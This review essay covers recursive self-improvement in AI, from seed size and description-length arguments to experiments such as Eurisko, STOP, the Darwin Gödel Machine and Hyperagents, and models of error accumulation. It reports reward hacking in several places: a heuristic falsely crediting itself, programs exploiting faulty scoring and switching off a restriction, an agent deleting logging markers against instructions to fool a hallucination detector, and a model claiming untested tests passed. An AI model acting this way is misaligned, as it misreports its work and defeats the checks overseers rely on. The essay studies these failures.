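Yampolskiy takes Mahoney's result to imply that very little knowledge gain would be possible in practice, which is right for information from outside the seed but not for ability. Suppose a closed program knows only the rules of noughts and crosses. Before its first move, it might play out all 255,168 possible games to find its best move. It could then write a successor containing a table of the best move in every position, which would answer after a single lookup. The table is much longer than the rules, but its description length is hardly any greater, because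 the rules and a short search procedure can regenerate it.

In a larger example from Yudkowsky, a program simulates the evolution of $10^{44}$ organisms, about as many as have lived on Earth by one estimate, and prints the winner of a competition among them. The winner may be far more capable than anything in the first generation, but its description length can exceed the program's by at most a small constant.

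Yudkowsky also answers an argument from the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program will ever stop. A program that solves this for every program up to a certain size cannot be much shorter than that size. Some people infer that a closed system can't get better at mathematics because it can't get longer in this sense. He replies that the theorem sets only an upper limit, which real solvers come nowhere near. Adding length doesn't bring a solver closer to that limit either, since random bits also add length.

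Yampolskiy reports a simpler objection, that an agent able to produce a more intelligent agent must already be equally capable. This objection doesn't account for how long the computation takes. According to a reply in *contra anton on kolmogorov complexity and recursive self*, a LessWrong discussion, a machine with unlimited time could simulate any machine it can build. But the machine it builds may run much faster than the simulation, and in practice it is more useful to have a proof tomorrow than in a million years.

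Von Neumann's explosive growth remains possible despite these examples, because by complexity he meant what a machine can do. But the description length of a closed deterministic machine grows by only a few bits, whatever the machine's size, so there is no critical size above which that growth becomes explosive.

The smallest seed that can improve itself may then be very small. A short program can list every possible program in order of length, test each one and keep the best. Given unlimited time, it will find any improvement its evaluator can detect. At a billion tests per second, though, trying every 100-bit program would take about 40 trillion years, and 100 bits is less than half the length of the Python example above.

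### Wang's model

Wenyi Wang (2018), in *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency*, calculated how much faster the search could be with an ideal evaluator. The model has a finite set of programs, one of which is the target. In each round, the current program generates a candidate and is replaced by it if the candidate scores better. Each program generates candidates with fixed probabilities that do not depend on earlier rounds, so the process is a Markov chain.

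A program's score is the expected number of rounds needed to reach the target from that program. Because the scores determine which candidates the evaluator accepts, and therefore how many rounds are needed, Wang avoids circularity by calculating the scores outward from the target. The target scores zero. The program that can reach it soonest is scored next, and the calculation then takes account of routes through that program.

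One of Wang's examples has four programs, with $p_1$ as the target. Program $p_2$ generates $p_1$ three times in four, so it needs 4/3 rounds on average to reach the target. Program $p_3$ picks one of the four at random and needs 8/3. Program $p_4$ cannot generate the target directly, but it generates $p_2$ 58% of the time, so it needs about 3.06 rounds. Judged only by what it can generate directly, $p_4$ would look useless, although it is only slightly slower than $p_3$.

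Wang then simulated random sets of between two and $2^{20}$ (just over a million) programs. The seed chose candidates uniformly at random, so it had no useful knowledge. Most other programs chose from small random subsets. The expected number of rounds grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of programs. All 100 runs on one of the largest sets reached the target. Choosing at random until the target came up would have taken about a million rounds on average.

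The speed came from the evaluator. Picking out one of $2^{20}$ programs takes 20 bits of information, and in these simulations neither the seed nor the random subsets held any information about the target. The evaluator's verdicts had to supply all 20 bits, at no more than one bit each, so logarithmic growth is about the best possible. Wang acknowledges that calculating the scores beforehand took longer than checking every program would have. A usable version would need a fast way to score a program, perhaps by its results on design tasks, and Wang leaves biased or noisy scores for later study. The model does show that a blank seed can be good enough when the evaluator is perfect.

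### A threshold in feedback

Real learning programs have often improved for a while and then stopped. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) reviews this history. Two programs by Douglas Lenat, AM and Eurisko, came closest to the open-ended learning that researchers wanted, but they also stopped improving after a promising start. So many attempts had ended this way that sceptics called the idea of unlimited self-improvement the "bootstrap fallacy".

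Hall thinks there may be a level of capability above which a learner can improve without limit. He distinguishes this from the ability to build one's equal, since a system might make endless copies as good as itself without ever improving. His strongest evidence is the scientific community, which keeps learning things that individual people find counterintuitive. He argues that a machine with human-level intelligence could imitate that community and so continue to improve. But scientists constantly get new data from experiments, so their progress is weak evidence about a system that lacks a comparable source.

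Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, look for the threshold in the strength of feedback. In their models, acceleration depends on the product of the elasticities around each feedback loop. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. Suppose making AI 10% better makes research 5% more productive, which then makes AI another 4% better. The product is 0.4, so the next gain is 1.6%, and the gains add up to only about 17%. If the product were 1.2, a 10% gain would lead to one of 12%, then 14.4%, and the improvement would sustain itself.

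Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculate from existing data that current AI development is below the point of self-sustaining acceleration, though the feedback seems to be getting stronger. Faster progress wouldn't by itself show that a system had crossed that point, because more people or machines working in parallel can speed up progress even as each improvement takes more work. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) instead measures recursive gain by whether a successor can make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources.

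### The case for a richer start

A seed large enough to improve may still improve too slowly to be useful. In 1997, McCarthy suggested that babies are born expecting objects to persist and ready for language, and that they may also expect objects to move continuously. In his later slides, he added that designers of a robot child could sometimes do better than evolution had.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* suggests that evolution might supply such knowledge because learning takes time and mistakes can be fatal. Innate knowledge makes most sense for things that matter to survival and have stayed the same throughout a species' history. The same test can help decide what to build into a seed. The bakery program would need a year to see every public holiday once, so giving it a calendar avoids a year of bad forecasts. A system that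 had to learn by experiment not to overwrite its evaluator might have no working evaluator left by the time it learned.

But built-in knowledge can also hold a learner back. Hall describes the argument that faster learning requires a stronger inductive bias, which makes the learner less general and more likely to get stuck at a local optimum. People have partly escaped this problem, since they grow up with intuitions about solid ground and a fixed up and down but have still learned that they live on a spinning planet. A seed could do the same if it could revise its built-in beliefs. Otherwise, every later generation would inherit any that were wrong.

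Yudkowsky's early writing on seed AI was about building in the capacity to get better at improving. A wiki entry, *recursive self improvement*, contrasts systems designed for this from the start with neural networks and with Cyc, a large project in which people entered knowledge by hand. On this view, neither a large store of facts nor a blank network gives the system a design it can work on.

### Can a system be too complex to understand itself?

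Yampolskiy suggests that any system complex enough to improve itself recursively may be too complex to understand itself. He calls this the Munchausen obstacle, after the baron who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. He observes that a squirrel can't understand how its own brain works. People can read their own DNA but don't know how it produces their intelligence. Even a seed system that can analyse itself completely may have descendants that can't, if the intelligence needed for self-understanding rises exponentially with complexity.

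He also argues that a system would need all its memory to model itself, leaving none to record the result. Von Neumann's design answers part of this objection, because a machine can carry a complete description of its working parts without an infinite regress. Predicting what those parts will do is harder, because in general a system can't foresee everything it will compute without doing the computation. This is why Zhang and colleagues stop their self-simulation after $T$ steps. An engineer would more likely run the candidate on a separate computer and watch what it did.

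A system may not need to understand a change to benefit from it. The bakery's proposer doubles $s$ without any knowledge of forecasting, and evolution produced brains without understanding anything. Both depend on a test to separate good changes from bad ones. Understanding reduces the number of failed attempts, and it matters most where the test is no help, such as when a proposed change would replace the test itself.

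The obstacle makes both very small and very large seeds less attractive. A small seed may not be intelligent enough to understand itself, even though it has little to understand. A large seed may be intelligent enough, but it has far more of itself to analyse. The small, separate core that makes a large seed easier to check would help with this too, because the system would mainly have to understand that core to change how it improves.

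## What happened when systems were started from small or simple seeds?

Since the 1970s, researchers have built self-improving programs with seeds ranging from hundreds of hand-written rules to nothing. They rarely compared a small seed with a large one on the same task, but their experiments show which errors appeared, and sometimes how much of a system's success came from the part that people wrote.

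### Eurisko's large stock of rules

Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat developed around 1980, started with a great deal of knowledge. Its predecessor, AM, explored mathematics using about 240 heuristics, or rules of thumb. One heuristic was to look at extreme cases, which led AM from counting divisors to the numbers with very few of them, the primes. AM couldn't change its heuristics, and Lenat blamed this when it stopped making many discoveries. In Eurisko he stored heuristics in the same form as other concepts, so that heuristics could create and edit other heuristics.

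Each heuristic in Eurisko had a score, called its worth, that went up when the heuristic contributed to a valuable discovery. Eurisko used heuristics with high scores more often. About every 12 hours of running time, Lenat also went through the results himself, deleted heuristics he thought were bad and rewarded those he liked.

Eurisko's best-known success was in a war game about designing space fleets. Lenat gave it about 150 concepts from the game, and it tested designs in simulated battles. Its fleets won the American championship in 1981 and again in 1982, after the organisers had changed the rules. Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit and Eurisko 40%.

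One of the new heuristics reached almost the maximum worth, although Lenat couldn't see what use it had. He found that whenever Eurisko made a valuable discovery, this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. It did no useful work, but each false credit raised its worth, and a higher worth gave it more chances to run. Heuristics could edit any of Eurisko's code, including any ordinary safeguard, so Lenat had to stop them from editing a small part of the program.

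Another faulty heuristic was that all machine-made heuristics were bad and should be deleted. It was itself machine-made, and Eurisko happened to delete it early on.

A smaller seed would have had the same weakness if its rules could record their own credit. It is also hard to say how much the large stock of heuristics helped without a comparison run from a smaller seed. Lenat and John Seely Brown concluded in 1984 that AM owed much of its success to the programming language Lisp. Short Lisp programs correspond closely to mathematical ideas, so a small change to a program often produced another meaningful idea. For example, removing one step from a test for identical lists produced a test for lists of equal length, which led AM to the concept of number.

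### AERA's protected goals

A small seed can also be necessary when engineers don't know everything their system will need. In *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues (2013) describe AERA, a design for controlling robots, power grids and other machinery in surroundings that nobody can fully specify beforehand. They argue that people cannot write all the knowledge such a system needs, so the system must write most of it, but they assume that no system can start from nothing.

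The designers tested a prototype, named S1, on conversation. Its seed contained four commands (move a hand, grab, release and point), models of what those commands do, and categories for what it perceived, such as an object's colour or a speaker's role. It also contained a few top-level goals, including pleasing the interviewer, which the designers defined as hearing "thank you" or a new question.

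A model in AERA is a small piece of code that links causes to effects. When a prediction failed or a goal succeeded unexpectedly, S1 wrote new models of what it had just observed. Each new model started with a low reliability rating, so it had little influence until its predictions came true. S1 deleted models that led to bad results. It therefore tested its changes through experience, whereas the original Gödel machine requires a proof before each change. Nivel and colleagues argue that a system which changes in such small steps needs no special protection against destroying itself. They acknowledge that its changes would be useless if its surroundings were too deceptive.

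S1 could not rewrite the part that manages its motivations, because doing so might have let it escape its designers' constraints. Lenat added a similar restriction to Eurisko as a repair, but S1's designers built theirs in from the start. The restriction kept S1's goals from drifting but also preserved any mistake in them. If a polite interviewer said "thank you" after a wrong answer, S1 would count the answer as a success, and no later change could correct that definition of success.

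In both experiments, S1 watched two people talk through animated figures on a screen, then took the place of one of them. The first conversation was about picking up and moving coloured blocks, and S1 watched it for about two and a half minutes, or 17 turns. The second was an interview about recycling with a vocabulary of 100 words. S1 watched about 20 hours of it, or 8,000 turns, and was given no grammar. Nivel and colleagues report no errors afterwards in either experiment. S1 had learned to point while saying "there" and to work out which object "it" meant. When a person deliberately gave long answers, S1 interrupted to keep the interview within its time limit. It had seen an interviewer interrupt before, but never in response to such slow early answers.

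The tests were easier than a record of zero errors suggests. Two of the system's developers played the parts in the first experiment, and the participants in both experiments tried not to make mistakes. The team kept S1 watching until it predicted the main events accurately, then judged its performance from videos. In the second experiment, they also restricted the speech recogniser's output to the 100 allowed words because the recogniser often misheard.

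The amount of testing also limits the conclusion. Each recording of S1 in the second experiment lasted tens of minutes. At the pace of the interviews S1 had watched, half an hour would contain about 200 turns, half of them S1's. If errors were independent, 100 turns without an error would still be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%, at the 95% confidence level.

The error count also started only after the learning had ended. A record of the wrong models that S1 wrote and discarded during those 20 hours would be better evidence of whether early errors disappear.

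### AutoML-Zero's empty programs

Real, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *AutoML-Zero*, used simulated evolution to search for machine-learning algorithms. Each candidate had one part to set up its memory, one to make predictions and one to learn from the correct answers. All three parts were empty at the start of the search.

The search built candidate programs using instructions from a list of about 65 basic mathematical operations. In each round, it picked the best candidate from a random sample of the population, copied it with a random change such as an added or deleted instruction, and discarded the oldest candidate. It scored candidates by their accuracy on small image-classification tasks.

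This process rediscovered linear models and then small neural networks trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network step by step to reduce its errors. The best evolved algorithm distinguished pairs of image classes with about 84% accuracy, compared with 82% for a hand-designed two-layer network and 78% for a linear model. The search also produced an enormous number of failures, and the researchers estimated that acceptable algorithms could be as rare as one in $10^{12}$ candidates. Much of the evolved code had no effect, and they had to remove it before they could explain how an algorithm worked.

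AutoML-Zero shows that a competent learner can evolve from an empty program. The system was not self-modifying in the full sense, however, because the evolved learners could not change how the search produced new ones. People wrote the mutation and selection rules, the list of operations and the tests, and all of these stayed fixed. A flaw in the tests would have affected every candidate, but no candidate could have made the flaw worse by altering the tests.

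### Short programs that call a language model

Language models made it possible to replace random changes with informed suggestions. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) observes that there was no feasible program that could rewrite its own code like a Gödel machine until powerful language-model agents arrived.

STOP, an early example by Zelikman and colleagues, started from a short improver that prompted a language model for several better versions of a program, scored them and returned the best. STOP then ran the improver on its own code and scored each new improver by how well the programs it improved performed on a task. The improver could change its prompts and search strategy, but the language model and the task's scoring function stayed fixed.

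With GPT-4 as the language model, average performance rose over successive rounds, and the final improver also beat the seed on other tasks. With the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, performance fell. This resembles von Neumann's complexity threshold, except that the short program stayed the same and only the language model differed.

The seed's design probably contributed to the decline. It returned the best of the new candidates without comparing them with the current version. If every candidate was poor, the least bad one became the next improver and then had to produce its own successor. One extra comparison would have let the seed keep a good version, although noisy scores could still have led to the wrong choice.

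STOP also produced programs that exploited their tests. One returned its answers in an array with an unexpected shape, and the faulty scoring code gave it an accuracy of more than 1,000%. In fewer than 1% of cases, the language models wrote code that switched off a restriction on what the program could do. Adding a warning about this to the prompt did not clearly help.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

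In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used the same agent to solve programming tasks and to edit its own code. They expected an agent that became better at programming to also become better at improving itself. The seed was a deliberately simple agent with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. The editing tool could only show or replace whole files.

The agent could rewrite its tools, prompts and way of working. The underlying language models, the benchmarks and the rules for choosing which agent to modify next stayed fixed. In each round, another language model read the chosen agent's test logs and suggested an improvement, which the agent tried to build into its own code.

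The system discarded new agents that didn't run or could no longer edit code. It put all the others in an archive, including those that scored worse than their parents. An agent's chance of becoming a parent was proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1+n},$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of tasks it solved and $n$ is its number of working children. An agent that solved half the tasks would start with a weight of 0.5, about ten times that of a childless agent that solved a fifth of them. After nine working children, its weight would fall to 0.05, roughly the same as the weaker agent's.

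After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks in a sample from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, compared with 20.0% for the seed. Among other changes, its lineage had gained a tool for replacing selected text without overwriting the whole file, and a procedure for making several attempts and picking the best.

Three comparison runs suggest where the gain came from. The best agent reached only 39.0% when the seed made all the changes, and 39.7% when the system always modified the highest-scoring agent. Without an archive, when each working agent replaced the one before it, the best score was 23.0%. But the full version cost about $22,000 to run, compared with about $10,000 each for the run in which the seed made all the changes and the run without an archive. Equal spending might have narrowed those gaps.

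Faulty changes were common. Only 51.3% of the agents in the full run could still do basic code editing, compared with 32.5% in both the run without an archive and the run in which the seed made all the changes. The archive kept such failures from ending the lineage. It also kept two ancestors of the best agent that scored lower than their parents. A system that accepted only immediate improvements would have discarded them.

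On Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the tasks used during the run and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The gain on the full benchmark is still large, but it is nearly a third smaller, as one would expect after choosing the best of many agents by a noisy score. An agent evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which it had never encountered, so the system had learned more than the answers to one set of tests.

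### An agent that removed the evidence

Zhang and colleagues also tried to use the system to correct a fault in the language model. In very long conversations, the model sometimes made up both the use of a tool and its results. In one example, it wrote that a set of software tests had passed, although it had never run them.

The agent's code added special markers to the log whenever the model used a tool. The researchers' detector used these markers to find imitated tool calls, since the markers appeared in the model's own text only when it was imitating a call. An agent could score up to 2 points by using real tools and avoiding imitations.

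One agent legitimately scored 1.67 out of 2. Agents in its lineage had improved the logging of tool use and tried methods such as deleting invented tool calls from the model's text. Another agent reached a perfect 2 after only two modifications. It had removed the markers from its code, despite an instruction not to change them, so the detector had nothing to find even though the model could still invent results.

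The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and they report that this kind of cheating was more frequent when the code was visible. But the agents could still change the log that determined their score, just as Eurisko's heuristics could write to the list that determined their credit. An evaluator's inputs therefore need protection as well as its code. In this case, software outside the agent could have recorded each tool call.

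The experiment also shows how a fault in a fixed component persists. Every agent used the same language model, so they all inherited its tendency to make up results. Later versions of the code could catch or remove the made-up results but could not correct the model itself.

### Making the improver editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine suggested improvements using a fixed, hand-written procedure specific to programming. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made this procedure editable too. Its seed combined a task agent, which sent each task to a language model once and returned the reply, with a meta agent, which modified the code of both agents. The meta agent's only instruction, apart from the location of the files, was "Modify any part of the codebase". The language model, the tests and, in the main experiments, the method for choosing parents remained fixed.

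On programming tasks, the new system improved about as much as its predecessor. On predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers, its accuracy rose from 0% to a median of 71% over five runs. The 0% starting point exaggerates the gain, because the seed scored zero for giving replies in the wrong format, and tossing a coin would score about 50%. A hand-built reviewer scored 63%.

On a robot-control task, the new system's score rose from 0.060 to 0.372. The older system, after researchers had adapted it by hand to each subject, scored 0.348 on that task and 59% on the papers. The new system needed no such adaptation, and the differences between the two systems were not statistically significant.

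An experiment by Zhang and colleagues gives better evidence that the improver itself had improved. They took meta agents that had evolved on the paper and robot tasks and gave them 50 rounds to improve a simple task agent at grading solutions to mathematics problems. The resulting graders reached a median accuracy of 62%. The original meta agent made no progress from the same starting point in the same number of rounds. Chen, Zhu and Zheng recommend this kind of swap test. Part of the gain again came from giving answers in the right format, since guessing at random among the four possible grades would score 25%.

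The evolved improver had added a record of past scores and a memory for notes on what had worked. Generation 64 predicted 61% of the paper decisions correctly and accepted 53% of the papers. By generation 66, accuracy had fallen to 52% and the acceptance rate had risen to 94%. In its notes, the system attributed this to an overcorrection in generation 65, and it tried to fix the problem by rewriting its instructions with explicit grounds for rejection. The memory let it trace a bad result to a particular change, which is difficult for a system that keeps only its latest version.

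The advantage of starting with an evolved improver shrank over a longer run. After 200 rounds on the mathematics task, with the improver free to keep changing, systems that started with evolved agents reached 64% and those that started from the simple seed reached 61%, which was not significantly different. Combining an evolved improver with a strong hand-built grader gave a best result of 70%, but the grader had started at 67%. These tests used 100 problems, so differences of a few points could easily be chance. Systems that started from the simple seed improved more slowly at first, but there is little sign that the seed limited how much they could eventually improve.

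Zhang and colleagues don't claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement. Their tasks, tests and language models were all fixed, and people had chosen them.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two other successors that changed different parts of the process. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how productive an agent's descendants are as a group, and Live-SWE-Agent adds to its own tools while it works on a problem.

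Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Recursa*, built a system that changes only its written instructions, reusable skills and notes, while the language model and surrounding software stay fixed. Before attempting the training tasks, the system reads documents about the subject and writes a guide that links each entry to its source. Later versions can use these links to check the claims they inherit. The system keeps an edit only if it fixes failures without causing new ones in a sample of tasks the system had already passed. On a benchmark of legal work, the share of unseen tasks on which the system met every requirement rose from 30% to 55% with one language model and from 35% to 46% with another.

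### How small were the recent seeds?

The programs that people wrote for these recent systems are short, but they rely on language models that companies trained on vast amounts of text. Anthropic and OpenAI have not published the sizes of the models behind the Darwin Gödel Machine. For scale, a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up about $1.1 \times 10^{12}$ bits, which is about a thousand times Turing's estimate for a machine that could pass his imitation game. A model of that size would be about 14 million times as large as a 10-kilobyte seed program.

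The seed agent of the Darwin Gödel Machine couldn't have rewritten its tools without a model that already knew how to program. Neither the agent nor its descendants had to discover what a file or a software test was. The whole system started with far more knowledge than Eurisko, even though Eurisko had many more hand-written rules.

The researchers' tests with different language models help to separate the program's contribution from the model's. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved by the seed agent and by the best evolved agent. The evolution used Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench, and the agents used o3-mini to solve the Polyglot tasks.

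| Language model | SWE-bench: seed | SWE-bench: evolved | Polyglot: seed | Polyglot: evolved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 | 14.2 | 30.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0 | 50.0 | 32.0 | 33.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 | 35.6 | 36.8 |

On SWE-bench, changing the model made little difference to the seed's score, while the evolved program scored much higher than the seed with all three models. On Polyglot, the seed with Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored slightly higher than the program produced by 80 rounds of evolution did with o3-mini. With either Claude model, the evolved program scored only about one point higher than the seed. The Polyglot figures give little support to Zhang and colleagues' claim that the improvements carry over between models.

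The seed's clumsy editing tool may explain the contrast. SWE-bench tasks can involve several files in a large project, so having to replace whole files could limit even a strong model. Most Polyglot tasks involve writing one file, which a strong model could do with the original tool.

The hand-written part of these seeds isn't always as simple as it looks. The *Hyperagents* seed included an editor that could replace a chosen piece of text, an ability that one lineage of the earlier Darwin Gödel Machine had to evolve.

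The argument that people can check a small seed therefore applies to only part of these systems. An engineer could read the seed program in an afternoon and find the missing comparison in STOP. The researchers found the language model's tendency to invent test results by watching it work, and reading its billions of numbers would not have revealed it. The large model has clues about what people want that a minimal seed lacks, but it may also have picked up mistakes from the human writing that supplied them.

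None of these experiments combined an almost empty starting point with a learner that directed its own improvement. AutoML-Zero's candidates began with almost no knowledge, but they never controlled the search. The newer systems let their products direct later changes, but only with the help of a large trained model. To test whether a learner should start simple, researchers would have to vary the size of the whole system, including the model.

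## Do small errors add up or die out over many generations?

A self-modifying system may change itself thousands of times, and a risk that looks negligible in one change can be large over a whole lineage. Suppose each change has a probability $p$ of ruining the system for good, independently of every other change. The lineage then survives $n$ changes with probability

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}.$$

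With $p = 0.001$, a lineage has about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 changes and about a one in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000. To have a 90% chance of surviving a billion changes, it would need a $p$ of about one in ten billion.

Only failures that nobody catches in time count towards $p$. If engineers notice 99% of the failures and go back to a saved generation, $p$ falls to 0.00001 and the chance of surviving 1,000 changes rises to 99%.

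This arithmetic is why Yudkowsky demands near-certainty for some changes. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a 2013 post that presents research by Yudkowsky and his colleague Herreshoff, requires that no self-modification add a significant independent chance of catastrophe. This allows some risk, since a mathematical proof is only as reliable as its axioms, but if the axioms are true, the thousandth proof adds no risk that the first didn't already carry. Testing lacks this property, because a thousand trials without a failure are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a failure rate of up to 0.3%. Showing that $p$ is below one in ten billion would take about 30 billion flawless trials.

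The requirement covers only changes that could be catastrophic, such as edits to code that affects how the system represents or interprets its goals. If the system could tell which changes were dangerous, it could test the others statistically.

### Falling risks and shared causes

The survival formula assumes that $p$ is the same for every change. If the risk falls quickly enough, a lineage may survive indefinitely. If successive changes carry risks of 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and so on, the chance of ever failing is about 1.1%. In general, as long as no single change is certain to fail, the chance of surviving forever is above zero exactly when the sum $p_1 + p_2 + p_3 + \dots$ is finite.

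A risk of $0.01/t$ at change $t$ also falls towards zero, but its sum grows without limit, so the lineage must fail eventually. But the sum grows so slowly that the lineage would still have an 81% chance of surviving a billion changes. For a real system, the total risk over the changes it will actually make matters more than whether it would survive infinitely many.

It is harder to argue that the risk should fall. Later generations may check their own changes better, and engineers may find old bugs. But a faulty evaluator can label bugs as improvements, and a more capable generation might then only add bugs faster.

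Independence is a strong assumption too. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the seed contains a flaw that makes each change fail with probability 0.01, and that without the flaw no change ever fails. The average risk per change is still 0.001, but the chance of surviving 1,000 changes is now 90% instead of 37%, because only seeds with the flaw can fail. Each safe change is also evidence that the flaw is absent, and after 100 of them the probability that the lineage contains it has dropped from 10% to 4%. A flaw that ruins one change in a million would be much harder to rule out, since it would almost certainly not cause a failure in the first 100.

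For a given average risk, a shared cause makes a single lineage less likely to fail, but many lineages from the same seed would tend to fail together.

### Bugs that build up unseen

A long safe record is much weaker evidence of future safety if harmless-looking bugs are accumulating, as Yampolskiy fears. Suppose one change in 100 leaves a silent bug and the system breaks once it has 20. After 1,000 changes it has ten bugs on average and only a 0.3% chance of having broken, so an engineer watching it would have seen almost no sign of trouble. The chance rises to 53% after 2,000 changes and 98% after 3,000.

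Even a bug that lowers the score can go unnoticed. Suppose the evaluator scores each version on 100 tasks, of which the system passes about half. Chance alone typically moves the score by about five points, which hides a bug that lowers it by a tenth of a point. Similarly, natural selection reliably removes a slightly harmful mutation only if it reduces fitness by more than roughly one divided by the effective population size, so larger populations can remove less harmful mutations. A larger set of tests likewise makes it possible to detect bugs with smaller effects.

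An evaluator that compares each version only with its parent could let through 200 of these bugs, one at a time, for a total loss of 20 points. Comparing the latest version with a saved copy of the seed would probably reveal a loss that large, unless useful changes had offset it.

### The size of an error

Survival probabilities treat failure as all or nothing, but a later generation can also make an error larger or smaller. Let $e_t$ again be the size of the error in generation $t$. The simplest rule for how it changes is

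$$e_{t+1} = a\,e_t + b.$$

Here $a$ is the factor by which a generation multiplies the error it inherits, and $b$ is the new error that each change adds. If $a$ is not 1, the error after $t$ generations is

$$e_t = a^t e_0 + b\,\frac{1-a^t}{1-a}.$$

The table shows a seed with an error of 20 in a lineage where each change adds 1.

| Generation | $a = 0.9$ | $a = 1$ | $a = 1.1$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
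| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 13.5 | 30 | 67.8 |
| 20 | 11.2 | 40 | 191.8 |
| 50 | 10.1 | 70 | 3,512 |

With $a = 0.9$, the error settles at $b/(1-a) = 10$, whatever it was in the seed. With $a = 1$, the seed's error remains and new error accumulates at a steady rate. With $a = 1.1$, the error grows exponentially.

How much a flawless seed helps therefore depends on $a$. If $a$ is 0.9, it helps only in the early generations. If $a$ is 1, its descendants always have 20 fewer units of error than the faulty seed's. If $a$ is 1.1, its descendants reach the same error levels as the faulty seed's, but 11 or 12 generations later. In all three cases, the flawless seed's descendants would stay flawless only if changes never added new errors.

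Several claims about self-improvement amount to claims about $a$ and $b$. A wrong goal that every generation faithfully pursues has $a = 1$ and $b = 0$. Yampolskiy's silent bugs have $a = 1$ and $b$ above zero until they damage the system's ability to judge its successors. After that, $a$ may rise above 1. One formal model of agents with limited rationality predicts exponential deterioration, which requires $a$ above 1.

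Different errors in the same system can also have different values of $a$. Suppose a system's factual errors start at 100 and halve in each generation, while an error in its goal starts at 0.01 and grows by 20% in each generation. After ten generations the total has fallen from 100 to 0.16, and the errors seem to be dying out, but by generation 50 the goal error alone has reached 91.

### Eigen's error threshold

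In biology, whether errors take over can depend on the length of the sequence being copied. In 1971, the chemist Manfred Eigen considered molecules that copy themselves imperfectly. Suppose the best sequence has $L$ units, each unit has a probability $u$ of being copied incorrectly, and the best sequence makes $s$ copies for every one that a faulty sequence makes. A copy of the best sequence is exact with probability $(1-u)^L$.

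In each round, the number of correct sequences is multiplied by $s(1-u)^L$, leaving aside the rare errors that happen to repair a faulty sequence. The number of faulty sequences is multiplied by 1 through their own copying, and the failed copies of the best sequence add more. The best sequence can therefore keep a share of the population only if

$$s(1-u)^L > 1, \qquad \text{or roughly} \qquad L < \frac{\ln s}{u}.$$

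This is the error threshold. With $s = 2$ and $u = 0.001$, the length limit is about 693 units. Correct sequences eventually make up 81% of the population if the design has 100 units, 21% if it has 500, and 0.3% if it has 690. In designs longer than 693 units, they disappear even though they still reproduce twice as fast as any rival.

Short designs tolerate copying errors better. Stronger selection is a poor substitute for a shorter design because the length limit depends on the logarithm of the advantage $s$. Raising $s$ from 2 to 20 only moves the limit to about 3,000 units, while halving the error rate doubles it.

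Eigen's calculation also produced a paradox about the origin of life. Without enzymes to correct copying errors, early molecules could have had only about 100 units, but a molecule needs many more than that to encode such enzymes. Later studies of ribozymes, RNA molecules that act as enzymes, suggested an error rate near 0.001 and a possible length of 7,000 to 8,000 units, which might be enough for crude repair. The limit can be that high if most errors are harmless. If nine in ten are, for example, the limit rises from 693 units to about 6,930. A minimal seed has a similar problem, since it may be unable to grow safely without a good evaluator, but including one makes the program longer.

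The comparison with software soon fails, however. Computers almost always copy files exactly, and checksums catch the rare errors, so a million-line program can pass through a thousand generations unchanged. Errors come from edits, and a 20-line edit doesn't put every other line at equal risk, though it can interfere with more code in a longer program. Edits also aren't random. A skilled proposer makes far fewer harmful changes than chance would, but it may also find changes that fool the evaluator, which random copying errors would seldom do. Unlike a molecule, a program can also be restored from an archived ancestor.

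Eigen's model fits better when a system writes its whole successor from scratch. If a language model rewrote a 1,000-line program and got one line in 1,000 wrong on average, 37% of the new versions would have no new fault. If it edited 20 lines at the same error rate, 98% would have none. Model collapse, where models learn from their predecessors' output, is closer to a full rewrite.

### Repair by redundancy

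In 1956, von Neumann showed how a machine could work reliably even if its parts fail at random. His simplest method is to compute each result three times and take the majority. If each of the three inputs to a vote is wrong with probability $\eta$, independently, the majority is wrong with probability $3\eta^2 - 2\eta^3$. The device that takes the vote can also fail. If it reverses its output with probability $\varepsilon$, the error after the vote is

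$$\eta' = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)(3\eta^2 - 2\eta^3).$$

When the voting device's failure rate $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, repeated voting brings the error down to about 1.03% and holds it there, however long the computation runs. Near that level, each vote removes about 94% of any extra error in its inputs, so $a$ is about 0.06. The error can't fall below $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is above one in six, voting increases the error until the output is no better than a coin toss.

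Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a similar remedy in 2016 for a problem in his plan for building capable systems. He wanted to combine many weak agents into a stronger one, train a new agent to match the combination, and repeat. But if ten agents each have a 1% chance of going wrong and any one of them can spoil the result, the combination goes wrong about 10% of the time. A few rounds could bring the failure rate close to 100%.

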